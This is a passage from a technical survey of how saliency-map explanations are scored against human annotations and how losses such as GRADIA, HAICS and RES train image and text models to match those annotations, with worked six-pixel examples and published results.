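| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first as the threshold increases, although its score is the same at all three thresholds. This suggests that its maps were already close to binary, while the graded maps lost more of the lesion as the threshold rose.

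Aksoy recommends the area under the IoU curve instead, which ranks XRAI first and LIME second. This avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold. But because only a binary map identical to the mask can score perfectly at every threshold, a graded map loses points even if it ranks every pixel correctly, as Map A does. Aksoy also integrates over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 without dividing by the width of that range, so the maximum score is 0.9. This accounts for the whole 10% gap that the paper reports between LIME's area and its single-threshold IoU.

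Tuning the threshold for each method is fairer, but it uses up annotations. In research on locating objects with ordinary classifiers, methods newer than CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, raised the reported accuracy on a bird dataset from 49.4% to 62.3%, but the papers used different thresholds. CAM used 0.2, a later method used 0.15, and another paper described choosing a value after "observing a few qualitative results". *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gave every method its best threshold and the same number of annotated images for tuning its other settings. Under those conditions, the five newest methods made no major improvement over CAM.

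The images used for tuning should be separate from the test images, as they are for the IoU scores of Rao and colleagues. This can lower measured accuracy only slightly if the tuning images have good annotations. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports that CAM located 70.4% of birds when the researchers chose the threshold on the test set, and 69.5% when they chose it on separate images with correct boxes. When they instead used one kind of automatically generated box, accuracy fell to 28.0%. Even a well-tuned threshold won't suit every image, since the best value may be 0.35 for one photograph and 0.6 for the next.

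A third possibility is to select as many pixels as the annotator marked. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark does this in its Relevance Rank Accuracy:

rank accuracy = (marked pixels among the K most salient) / K, where K is the number of marked pixels

Map A scores 1 again. Map B has only one value above 0, so its score depends on how the software breaks the tie between the other five pixels, and can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Because this method always selects the right number of pixels, it can't detect when a map is too broad or too narrow. A map with saliency spread over the whole photograph can score as well as a compact one if their top K pixels are the same.

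### Lessons from eye-tracking research

Researchers who predict where people look have the same problem. Their models produce continuous maps, while an eye tracker records separate points where the gaze rested, called fixations. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* divides the available scores into two groups. Location-based scores use the predicted value at each fixation. Distribution-based scores compare the predicted map with a continuous map made by blurring the fixations.

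AUROC is the most widely used location-based score in this field, where it usually goes by AUC. A common alternative is Normalized Scanpath Saliency (NSS), which measures how far the values at fixated pixels lie above the average:

NSS = (mean saliency at fixated pixels − mean saliency of all pixels) / standard deviation of all pixels

With marked pixels in place of fixations, Map A has an NSS of 0.78 and Map B has 0.45. Adding a constant to the map or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change NSS. Squaring the values does change NSS, but not AUROC. NSS also falls when many background pixels have a little saliency, which barely affects AUROC if the fixated pixels still rank higher. *A method for estimating roadway billboard salience* (2025) reports both NSS and AUROC for this reason.

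Blurring the fixations allows for measurement error and for places where additional viewers would have looked. In the benchmark that the 2016 study used, the blur had a standard deviation of about 35 pixels. The blur's width is another arbitrary choice, and it can change the results a great deal.

Some distribution-based scores also react violently to zeros. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rescales both maps to add up to 1 and computes:

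KL divergence = sum over all pixels of target × log(target / prediction)

A lower KL divergence is better, and a prediction of 0 where the target is positive makes it infinite unless the software adds a small constant. With the mask as the target, Map A scores 0.33 and Map B scores infinity, although Map B has a perfect energy score. In the eye-tracking benchmark, using one viewer's fixations to predict the other viewers' gave a KL divergence of 6.19, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map. The single viewer did far better on NSS, scoring 1.65 against the uniform map's 0. A real person's gaze is a better guide than a uniform map, so KL divergence is a poor choice for maps with many zeros.

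Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, showed that no map can be best under every score, even if the researcher knows exactly how likely people are to look at each pixel. They invented such a probability distribution, drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it, and tested five maps under seven scores. Under each score, the map designed for it did best. They therefore suggested that researchers publish a probability distribution and derive a separate map for each score.

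That solution is hard to apply to explanations, because a gradient or Grad-CAM map isn't a prediction of where an annotator will mark. The scores can still be used. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) applies AUC and NSS to model explanations, but its reference maps are continuous, so it keeps only their most salient pixels. This still requires an arbitrary threshold, now applied to the reference maps.

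### Hard and soft scores for text

Some text models select words outright, and others give every word a graded score. DeYoung and colleagues use different measures for the two kinds of output in their ERASER benchmark. For hard selections they report two versions of F1, a standard combination of precision and recall. Token F1 counts individual tokens:

token F1 = 2 × (tokens both selected and marked) / (tokens selected + tokens marked)

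For a single text, token-level F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. IOU F1 counts whole phrases instead, and accepts a selected phrase as correct if its IoU with a marked phrase exceeds 0.5. The metric for soft scores is the area under the precision-recall curve, which avoids choosing a threshold.

The two hard measures, IOU F1 and token F1, can rank models differently. On film reviews, a model trained on human marks scored 0.124 on IOU F1 and 0.285 on token F1. The same model trained without the marks scored 0.012 and 0.322, probably because it selected many relevant words but few complete phrases.

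The soft measure should be compared with a random baseline. On a dataset of common-sense questions, input gradients had a precision-recall area of 0.585, slightly below the 0.594 that random scores reached. On long medical articles, attention weights scored 0.506, while random scores reached 0.014 because the annotators marked only a tiny part of each article. The medical result is therefore much stronger, even though its area is lower.

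Many studies convert continuous scores to binary ones by selecting the same number of top-scoring words in every text. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) sets this number to the average length of the human annotations, which is 3 words for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for ungrammatical sentences. The average fits some texts badly. If an annotator marked 4 words of a sentence and the method must select 15, even a perfect ranking has a token F1 of 2 × 4 / (15 + 4) = 0.42.

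Mihaila's method is a small network trained to predict human marks from a language model's attention weights. It scored 0.473 on hate speech, compared with 0.396 for the best existing method. But it selects every word that scores above 0.5, so it can pick two words in one text and twelve in another, while the existing methods must always pick nine. Some of its advantage may come from this flexibility. Mihaila also reports AUROC, which is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how many words a method selects.

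### What people accept as agreement

All these formulas approximate a person's judgement of whether a map fits. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people to make that judgement. One group of 30 saw Grad-CAM maps as binary masks, another saw them as contour lines, and the third saw them as heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants saw one photograph with nine versions of the same saliency map, which differed in settings such as the threshold, and selected every version that captured the object well. Zhao and colleagues left out obvious matches and misses because they expected the display format to matter mainly in doubtful cases.

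They compared the number of selected versions with the map's IoU, thresholding the map halfway between its lowest and highest values. For each rise of 0.1 in IoU, participants selected about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with binary masks. People evidently use different levels of saliency when the display shows them. In a heatmap, they can disregard a dim patch beside a polar bear, whereas a binary mask makes that patch look as important as the bear.

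They were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They selected an average of 3.59 of the nine versions for maps that overestimated the object and 2.41 for maps that underestimated it. IoU doesn't reflect this preference. For an object of 100 pixels, a map that highlights 400 pixels including the whole object and a map that highlights only 25 pixels inside it both have an IoU of 0.25. If each map's saliency is even across its highlighted area, the energy score is 0.25 for the larger map and 1 for the smaller one, although participants tended to prefer maps that covered too much.

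The preferred threshold also varied. Participants favoured higher thresholds for maps that overestimated the object, because raising the threshold trimmed the excess, and lower thresholds for maps that underestimated it. A single threshold for a whole dataset therefore doesn't match how people judge the maps.

People accepted maps with near-binary values more readily. Zhao and colleagues measured how close a map was to binary using entropy, which is low when most of the map's values are concentrated at a few levels. In the analysis of how many versions people selected, the overall effect of entropy could not be distinguished from zero, although it was clearer for maps that overestimated the object. In a second analysis, which predicted whether someone would select a particular version, higher entropy clearly reduced acceptance of binary masks and contours. The design may have contributed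 to this result, because changing the threshold of a near-binary map hardly alters its appearance, so someone who accepts one version is likely to accept most of the others.

The study covers only Grad-CAM's coarse maps, and most participants probably had little background in AI. They also judged only plausibility, not faithfulness.

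## Training a model to match the binary mask directly

The simplest explanation loss penalises the distance between the saliency map and the mask, using the mask's zeros and ones as target values. GRADIA and HAICS, two methods for image classifiers, use this kind of loss. They need no threshold or ranking, but they assume that every marked pixel matters equally, which the annotator never said.

### The absolute difference

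GRADIA is the training method that Gao and colleagues built for the gender recognition task in which annotators correct a model's heatmaps. It produces a Grad-CAM map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and compares it with the annotator's mask pixel by pixel:

absolute-difference loss = (sum over all pixels of |mask − saliency|) / (number of pixels)

Many papers call this the L1 loss. Gao and colleagues use min–max rescaling, while Rao and colleagues divide by the maximum when they use the same loss. The six-pixel maps already peak at 1, so they can go straight into the formula:

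| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Map A, difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Map B, difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

Map A ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked one, but its differences add up to 1.6, not far below Map B's 2.0. Most of Map A's total comes from inside the mask, where pixels 3 and 5 have saliencies of 0.6 and 0.4 and the loss pushes both up to 1. The loss reaches zero only when all three marked pixels have the same saliency.

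Gao and colleagues also considered squaring the differences. They found the absolute difference more robust to annotators' errors, because the squared version gave high losses along the borders of the masks, where the marked area may not belong to the object. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that annotators mark a certain kind of border pixel in 70% of photographs, and the network can't predict in which ones. If it gives these pixels a saliency of s, the average losses are:

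absolute: 0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s, which is lowest at s = 1

squared: 0.7 × (1 − s)² + 0.3 × s², which is lowest at s = 0.7

When 70% of the labels for a pixel mark it as important, minimizing the absolute difference pushes the network's output toward 1, the majority label. This helps if the other 30% are annotation mistakes. If they reflect real doubt about whether the pixel matters, 0.7 would be a better target.

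### Two accounts of the HAICS loss

In *Human-AI interactive and continuous sensemaking* (HAICS), Shen, Liao and colleagues (2021) built a browser tool that shows a classifier's heatmap and lets the user scribble corrections on it. They report that this feedback significantly improved accuracy on a real-world dataset.

Later papers agree that HAICS uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, but they disagree about which pixels it covers. Rao and colleagues give a version that acts only inside the mask:

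cross-entropy inside the mask = −(sum over marked pixels of log(saliency)) / (number of marked pixels)

In *RES*, by contrast, Gao and colleagues describe a binary cross-entropy loss that uses both positive and negative annotations. The usual formula for such a loss, before averaging, is:

binary cross-entropy = −(sum over positive pixels of log(saliency)) − (sum over negative pixels of log(1 − saliency))

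With the first version, Map A has a loss of (0.51 + 0 + 0.92)/3 = 0.48. Map B's loss is infinite, like its KL divergence, because two marked pixels have a saliency of 0. Adding a small constant to the saliency avoids this, but the loss then depends largely on the constant. Map B's loss is about 4.6 with a constant of 0.001 and about 10.7 with a constant of 0.0000001.

The first version also has a serious flaw. It gives a perfect loss of 0 to a map with a saliency of 1 at every pixel, so a watermark in the corner of the photograph can keep all its saliency. Rao and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't explicitly discourage the model from using spurious features. The second version fixes this wherever annotators have marked pixels as negative. Its loss is infinite if the map's peak, which is always 1 after division by the maximum, falls on a negative pixel.

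Both cross-entropy versions of HAICS probably suit scribbles better than the absolute difference does, because they can ignore unlabelled pixels. The absolute difference would push saliency to 0 on every part of the object that the scribble misses. Using HAICS against shortcuts requires the version with negative annotations, and a paper that reports results for "HAICS" should state which version it used.

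The original evidence for HAICS is fairly limited. *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang et al., 2022) criticizes it for lacking an extensive evaluation and a user study, and for requiring a change to the pretrained network's architecture to produce heatmaps.

### Uniformity pressure

Both losses create uniformity pressure by pushing every marked pixel towards a saliency of 1, and therefore towards the same saliency as every other marked pixel. Absolute difference pushes equally on all marked pixels below 1, while cross-entropy pushes hardest on those with the lowest saliency. Raising a marked pixel from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the total absolute difference by 0.1 and the total cross-entropy by 0.22. Raising one from 0.9 to 1 also lowers the total absolute difference by 0.1, but lowers the total cross-entropy by only 0.11.

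A network can also satisfy this pressure by weakening its best evidence. Suppose the raw saliency of pixel 4 in Map A falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and nothing else changes. Dividing by the new maximum gives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Map A with a lower peak | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

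The total absolute difference improves from 1.6 to 1.33, and the cross-entropy inside the mask from 0.48 to 0.14. But the energy score drops from 0.77 to 0.73, because the model now relies a little less on the flower and a little more on the background. If pixel 4 showed the feature that identifies the species, training has made the explanation worse.

Coarse annotations make the problem worse. Even the tightest box around a round flower includes some background, and a map that highlights only the flower has an absolute difference of 1 at each of those background pixels. A map that fills the whole box has a loss of 0, so training favours it. If each side of the box is 50% longer, the flower fills only 35% of it, and most of the pixels where the loss raises saliency are background. When Rao and colleagues enlarged their training boxes by up to 50%, models trained with the absolute difference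 performed worse as the boxes grew.

### Attention weights that add up to 1

Text models have an additional problem, because the attention weights from one token to all the others always add up to 1. If an annotator marks four words, a mask of ones adds up to 4, and no set of attention weights can match it. The usual solution is to divide the mask by the number of marked words:

target for word i = (mask at word i) / (number of marked words)

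*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used this target to train models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One example pairs "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" with "A dog is sleeping in his bed". A crowd worker explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The mask marks words that also occur in the explanation, except very common ones such as "a". The marked words are "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog", so each of the four gets a target of 0.25.

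The explanation loss is the sum of the squared differences between the attention weights and these targets. It also pushes the weights toward uniformity. If a model divides its attention equally between "swims" and "sleeping", the two words that contradict each other, the weights on all four marked words are each off by 0.25, and the loss is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. A model that spreads its attention evenly over all 13 words, including "in" and "his", has a loss of only 0.17.

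Even so, the method worked. Stacey and colleagues trained the language model BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs, with the explanation loss on the last layer's attention from the special token that the model uses for its prediction. Each layer has 12 separate sets of attention weights, known as heads. Applying the loss to just the three heads that benefited most worked better than applying it to all 12, perhaps because the other nine could keep their own functions. The results below are averages over 25 training runs:

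| Test set | Ordinary BERT | With explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the same source as the training data | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| Hard examples from SNLI | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52% | 73.36% |
| HANS, built to defeat simple word-matching rules | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 31.81% | 31.41% |

The gains are small, but a control experiment makes them more convincing. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, SNLI accuracy fell to 89.50%, below ordinary BERT. The improvement therefore came from which words the targets marked, not from constraining attention in general. With the stronger DeBERTa model, SNLI accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, to 92.69%.

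The hard SNLI examples are those that a model gets wrong if it sees only the second sentence. Ordinary BERT gave 23% of its attention to the first sentence and the separator after it, compared with 51% when the explanation loss covered all 12 heads. This suggests that the loss partly worked by making the model compare the two sentences. For that purpose, it may not matter much whether "dog" and "swims" should get equal weight.

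In the best version, Stacey and colleagues averaged the targets from words that annotators had highlighted directly with those from the written explanations, so the targets were not strictly uniform either. If someone highlighted two words and the explanation contained four, a word in both sets would get (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375, and a word only in the explanation would get 0.125. Accuracy on the development set was 90.46% with the averaged targets, 90.41% with highlights alone and 90.35% with written explanations alone. With only five runs, these differences are too small to show that graded targets are better.

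### GRADIA's feedback loop

GRADIA asks for masks only where the model seems to need them. Gao and colleagues trained a network on 3,500 photographs of men and women, then showed an annotator its heatmaps for another 750. The annotator judged a heatmap reasonable if it showed enough of the person to classify them and no contextual objects. Gao and colleagues combined this judgement with the accuracy of the prediction to get four groups, which they call the Reasonability Matrix:

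| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | leave alone | correct the map |
| Wrong prediction | correct the map | correct the map |

The heatmap was unreasonable for 232 photographs and the prediction was wrong for 119. Some had both faults, so 295 needed a mask, which the annotator drew by hand. Gao and colleagues then continued training on the original data plus the three groups with a fault. The loss for each of these groups is:

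group loss = α × task loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

Each group has its own α. If the prediction is right but the map is unreasonable, an α below 0.5 makes sense, because only the map needs to change.

They compared four versions of the model on 750 test photographs. Three people voted on whether each map was reasonable, and seven others rated its quality from 1 to 5.

| Masks used | Accuracy | IoU | Reasonable maps | Average rating |
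|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.23 | 45.2% | 2.82 |
| 119, for wrong predictions | 82.5% | 0.32 | 72.4% | 3.68 |
| 232, for unreasonable maps | 81.9% | 0.34 | 79.5% | 3.81 |
| 295, for either fault | 82.9% | 0.36 | 81.6% | 3.97 |

Training with fewer than 300 masks made the heatmaps much more plausible, while accuracy did not change significantly. Gao and colleagues credit the Reasonability Matrix with part of the improvement, but the versions that used it also had more masks. A fairer test would have compared training with 232 masks for photographs with unreasonable maps to training with 232 masks for randomly chosen photographs.

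The highlighted areas also became smaller, sometimes so small that they no longer contained anything recognisable. A possible explanation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, is that the absolute difference pushes saliency down outside the mask as well as up inside it. Highlighting an extra patch of the image lowers the loss only if more than half of the patch lies inside the mask. Grad-CAM works with large cells, so when a cell covers a thin arm and a lot of background, the loss is lower if the cell stays dark.

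They suspect that the narrower focus caused some errors, because wrong predictions with reasonable maps rose from 33 to 94. But total wrong predictions fell from 134 to 128, so most of the increase probably came from photographs that the model would have got wrong anyway and that now had better maps.

A second experiment compared GRADIA with the Attention Branch Network, which produces its heatmap in a separate branch. Training that branch on 433 masks raised its IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that people found reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. Nearly all the maps showed enough of the person, but 706 of the 750 also included contextual objects, compared with 112 for GRADIA.

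Gao and colleagues found that GRADIA improved prediction more when they had very little training data. It improved the classifier's AUROC by 7.7% with one photograph per class and by 1.9% with 50 per class. These gains may not be reliable, since both GRADIA and HAICS reduced accuracy in the later RES experiments on a similar task with 10 or 20 training photographs in total.

The feedback loop was also slow. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their system was not really interactive, because users could not see the effect of a correction in real time. The method of He and colleagues reduces the work by letting users click on regions that should or should not matter instead of drawing outlines. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) presents DeepFuse, a tool that helps engineers find unreasonable heatmaps and redraw their boundaries. Twelve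 experienced engineers used it over two days to produce more accurate models than the best existing method did.

### When direct matching is a good choice

Direct matching is easy to implement, and with Grad-CAM it adds no parameters to the network. It also trains the map to cover the whole marked region, which is an advantage when all of that region matters. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, the absolute difference produced the best IoU scores. The choice of metric explains part of this success, because they measured IoU against boxes, and the absolute difference trains the map to fill a box.

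Their experiment with birds is better evidence, because it measured predictions. In the training photographs, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so the background alone was enough to classify them. The test photographs also included the opposite combinations. Rao and colleagues provided boxes for only 1% of the training photographs and applied the absolute-difference loss to the last layer of an ordinary network. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.8%, and accuracy for landbirds on water rose from 39.6% to 57.1%. For waterbirds on land, accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 55.4%, and it fell to 51.1% when they applied the loss to the input layer instead.

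The boxes were coarse, but most of the misleading background lay outside them, so lowering the saliency there probably helped more than raising the saliency of the background inside them hurt. Direct matching should be even safer with a tight outline of a skin lesion, if the diagnosis depends on the lesion's full extent. It is a poor choice when the task is to tell a husky from a similar breed and the mask outlines the whole dog, because the loss would push the saliency of the dog's back as high as that of its eyes.

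## Converting in both directions: the RES method

The absolute-difference and cross-entropy losses pull a graded saliency map towards a target of zeros and ones. RES, which Gao and colleagues designed for rough and incomplete annotations, converts each side into the other's format instead. It thresholds the saliency map and compares the result with the original mask, and it also softens the mask and compares the result with the original map. The explanation loss adds the two comparisons together:

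RES loss = max(0, |thresholded map − mask| − α) + |saliency map − softened mask|

The vertical bars stand for the total difference over the labelled pixels, and α is a tolerance for annotation errors. I call the two parts the threshold comparison and the graded comparison.

### Thresholding the saliency map

The threshold comparison uses +1 and −1 instead of the 1 and 0 of a binary mask. A pixel in the thresholded map is +1 if its saliency is at least the threshold a, and −1 otherwise. In the mask, a pixel is +1 if it is annotated as positive, −1 if negative and 0 if unlabeled. A labeled pixel adds 0 to the difference if its values in the map and the mask match, and 2 if they don't.

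Suppose the annotator marked the three flower pixels in the wildflower row as positive and the other three as negative, giving the mask −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1. Thresholding Map A at 0.35 produces the same row, so its loss is 0. Map B has no saliency on pixels 3 and 5, so it gets both wrong at every threshold above 0 and has a loss of 4.

This removes the pressure toward uniform saliency, because raising a marked pixel's saliency further once it has passed the threshold does not reduce the loss. For a single image, the threshold comparison can reach zero exactly when every positive pixel has higher saliency than every negative one, which is also the condition for a perfect AUROC.

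The formula is stricter with several images because it uses one threshold for all of them. Map A needs a threshold above 0.3 and no higher than 0.4. If the background in another photograph reaches 0.5 and the flower starts at 0.6, that photograph needs a threshold above 0.5. Any shared threshold puts some pixels on the wrong side, even though both maps rank their pixels perfectly.

The tolerance α comes from the triangle inequality. Imagine an ideal annotation that nobody has drawn. Then:

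distance from map to ideal ≥ (distance from map to annotation) − (distance from annotation to ideal)

α estimates the last distance, which is the size of the annotator's mistakes. If the map differs from the annotation by no more than α, those mistakes could explain the whole difference, so the loss is zero. The loss is therefore a lower bound on the true error, and pushing down a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls. There is some reassurance, though. If α is right, a map with no loss is within α of an annotation that is within α of the ideal, so the map is at most 2α from the ideal.

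Nobody knows the right α for a real dataset. Gao and colleagues picked the values that gave the best accuracy on held-out photographs, which were very small: 0.001 for one task and 0.01 for the other. If the difference is averaged over a 224 × 224 pixel image, an α of 0.001 allows about 25 wrong pixels, but an outline drawn 4 pixels too tight around a flower 80 pixels across leaves out about 955.

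### Finding the threshold

Every labelled pixel sets a condition on the threshold. A positive pixel with a saliency of 0.6 requires a threshold of at most 0.6, and a negative pixel with a saliency of 0.3 requires one above 0.3. The best threshold is the one that satisfies the most conditions. The count can only change at a saliency value that occurs in the map, so for Map A there are six candidates:

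| Threshold | Positive pixels satisfied | Negative pixels satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.4 satisfies all six.

Checking every candidate against every pixel would take 400 million checks for an image with 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative pixels. RES instead sorts the saliency values of the two groups separately. A candidate's position in its own sorted list gives the number of satisfied conditions in that group. A binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, gives the number in the other group. The whole procedure takes about half a million steps for the same image, and its time grows as m log m, where m is the size of the larger group.

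The published pseudocode counts a negative pixel as satisfied when its saliency equals the threshold, although the definition gives that pixel +1. For Map A it would return 0.3, which puts pixel 6 on the wrong side of the threshold. A threshold halfway between two neighbouring saliency values, such as 0.35, avoids the problem.

### Making the threshold trainable

A hard threshold gives the network nothing to learn from. If the saliency of pixel 5 rises from 0.40 to 0.41, its thresholded value stays at +1, so the derivative is zero. RES therefore separates the two jobs. It searches for the best threshold while the network stays fixed, and then it updates the network with a smooth substitute for the threshold. The substitute is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1:

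smooth threshold = tanh(γ × (saliency − a))

The slope γ sets how steep the curve is. With a threshold of 0.35 and an illustrative slope of 10, Map A gives:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mask | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Smooth threshold | −0.99 | −0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

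The differences total about 1.2, and pixels 5 and 6 account for 90% of that. Training pushes pixel 5 upwards about 30 times as hard as pixel 3, whereas the plain absolute difference pushes both equally. Concentrating on the pixels nearest the threshold makes sense if their labels are right, but these pixels may well lie near the outline, where annotators make most of their drawing errors. If pixel 6 is the tip of a petal that the outline cut off, training pushes it hard in the wrong direction.

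The curve is also flat far below the threshold, so a badly wrong pixel gets almost no gradient. Pixel 3 in Map B has a saliency of 0, and at a threshold of 0.5 its difference is almost 2, the maximum. Yet its gradient is more than 4,000 times smaller than that of pixel 5 in Map A. The graded comparison provides the missing gradient, at least if it uses the absolute difference, whose gradient is equally strong however wrong a pixel is.

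Gao and colleagues prove that the smooth version approaches the hard threshold as γ grows without limit. The proof covers values above and below the threshold, but exactly at the threshold the curve stays at 0 for every γ. The proof also doesn't show how to choose γ, because a very large γ makes the curve so steep that it brings back the zero derivatives the smooth version was meant to remove.

### Softening the mask

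The version called RES-G blurs the mask with a Gaussian kernel, a small grid of weights that are largest in the centre and fall off with distance. A simple one for a row of pixels has the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so each new value is half the pixel's own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Gao and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, and the absolute difference gives:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
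|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Softened mask | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Map A, difference | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Map B, difference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

Map A differed from the original mask by 1.6 and Map B by 2.0. Softening the mask more than halves the loss for Map A but does not change it for Map B, so the loss separates the two maps much more clearly.

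The blur is a reasonable way to express doubt about where the border lies. If pixel 6 is part of a petal, 0.25 is a better target than 0. On a long straight edge, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels gives a target of 0.5 on the edge, 0.84 four pixels inside it and 0.16 four pixels outside.

The blurred mask doesn't measure importance, however. Pixel 4 gets a target of 1 only because it is in the middle of the marked region. In an outline of a husky, the tips of the ears get lower targets than the middle of the back, even if the ears are better evidence of the breed. Deep inside a large region, the blurred mask is still 1 everywhere, so the graded comparison still pushes saliency there to be uniform.

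A fixed blur won't suit every photograph or annotator, so Gao and colleagues also built RES-L, which learns its kernel's weights during training. The kernel is 64 pixels square and moves across the mask in steps of 32 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, this produces a 7 × 7 grid, the same size as the last feature maps of ResNet50, the network in their experiments. Each target then summarises the annotation around one Grad-CAM cell. They also tried five layers of smaller kernels, which did worse on held-out photographs, perhaps because there were few training images.

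Learning the target together with the network creates a problem, because the loss can fall while the network stays the same. For Map A, the best symmetric three-pixel kernel, with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, lowers the difference from 0.7 to 0.5 without changing the saliency. For Map B, a kernel of zeros sets every target to 0 and lowers the difference from 2 to 1, although the map still misses most of the flower.

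The threshold comparison always uses the original mask, and a single kernel has to serve all the training images, which limits how far RES-L can make its targets easier to match. But Gao and colleagues don't show what their kernels learned, so it is hard to know whether the targets are better or just easier.

### Penalising only labelled pixels

Blurring can't recover a wildflower that the annotator missed altogether. RES handles such omissions by applying both comparisons only to pixels with a positive or negative annotation, so the network isn't penalized for any saliency it gives the missed flower.

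This works only if the annotators supply negative marks. Suppose they mark the three flower pixels in the row and leave the rest unlabelled. The only conditions on the threshold are then upper limits. A threshold of 0 satisfies them for any map, so the hard threshold comparison adds no penalty. In the graded comparison, Map A has a difference of 0.15 + 0 + 0.35 = 0.5 over the marked pixels, and a map with a saliency of 1 at every pixel has 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5. RES therefore penalizes the two maps equally, and a watermark in the corner would keep all its saliency, as it does under the version of HAICS that acts only inside the mask.

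Treating everything outside the outline as negative solves that problem but removes the benefit, because every pixel is then labelled and training penalises saliency on the missed flower just as GRADIA does. The restriction helps only when annotators mark some regions as irrelevant and leave others unlabelled. The paper explains how people outlined the relevant areas of each photograph but not how the negative marks were produced, which makes this part of the method difficult to reproduce.

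### Results on two image tasks

Gao and colleagues tested RES on telling men from women in everyday photographs and on telling natural scenes, such as waterfalls and rainforests, from urban ones, such as bridges and driveways. Each task had 1,600 annotated photographs. They used only 100 for training, to imitate a project with few annotations, and split the rest evenly between choosing settings and testing. Every method started from the same pretrained ResNet50 and used Grad-CAM maps divided by their maximum. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs:

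| Method | Gender accuracy | Gender IoU | Scene accuracy | Scene IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.35 | 13.68 | 93.42 | 38.55 |
| GRADIA | 70.01 | 16.66 | 95.03 | 39.60 |
| HAICS | 69.29 | 17.56 | 94.89 | 41.29 |
| RES-G | 71.33 | 22.97 | 95.91 | 45.97 |
| RES-L | 70.39 | 23.60 | 95.53 | 44.64 |

On the gender task, RES-G classified about 22 more of the 750 test photographs correctly than ordinary training did. It beat GRADIA by only about 10 photographs, or 1.3 percentage points, and GRADIA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on that ranking. The IoU results are much clearer. Both versions of RES beat GRADIA by more than 6 points on the gender task, where no method's IoU had a standard deviation much above 1 point.

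A second experiment repeated the gender task with 10, 20, 50 and 100 training photographs. RES was more accurate than ordinary training at every size, by 2% to 5% in relative terms, while GRADIA and HAICS did worse than ordinary training with 10 or 20. Gao and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfit to errors in the masks, which is plausible because one bad outline matters more among 10 than among 100. This experiment is probably the best evidence that RES handles rough annotations better.

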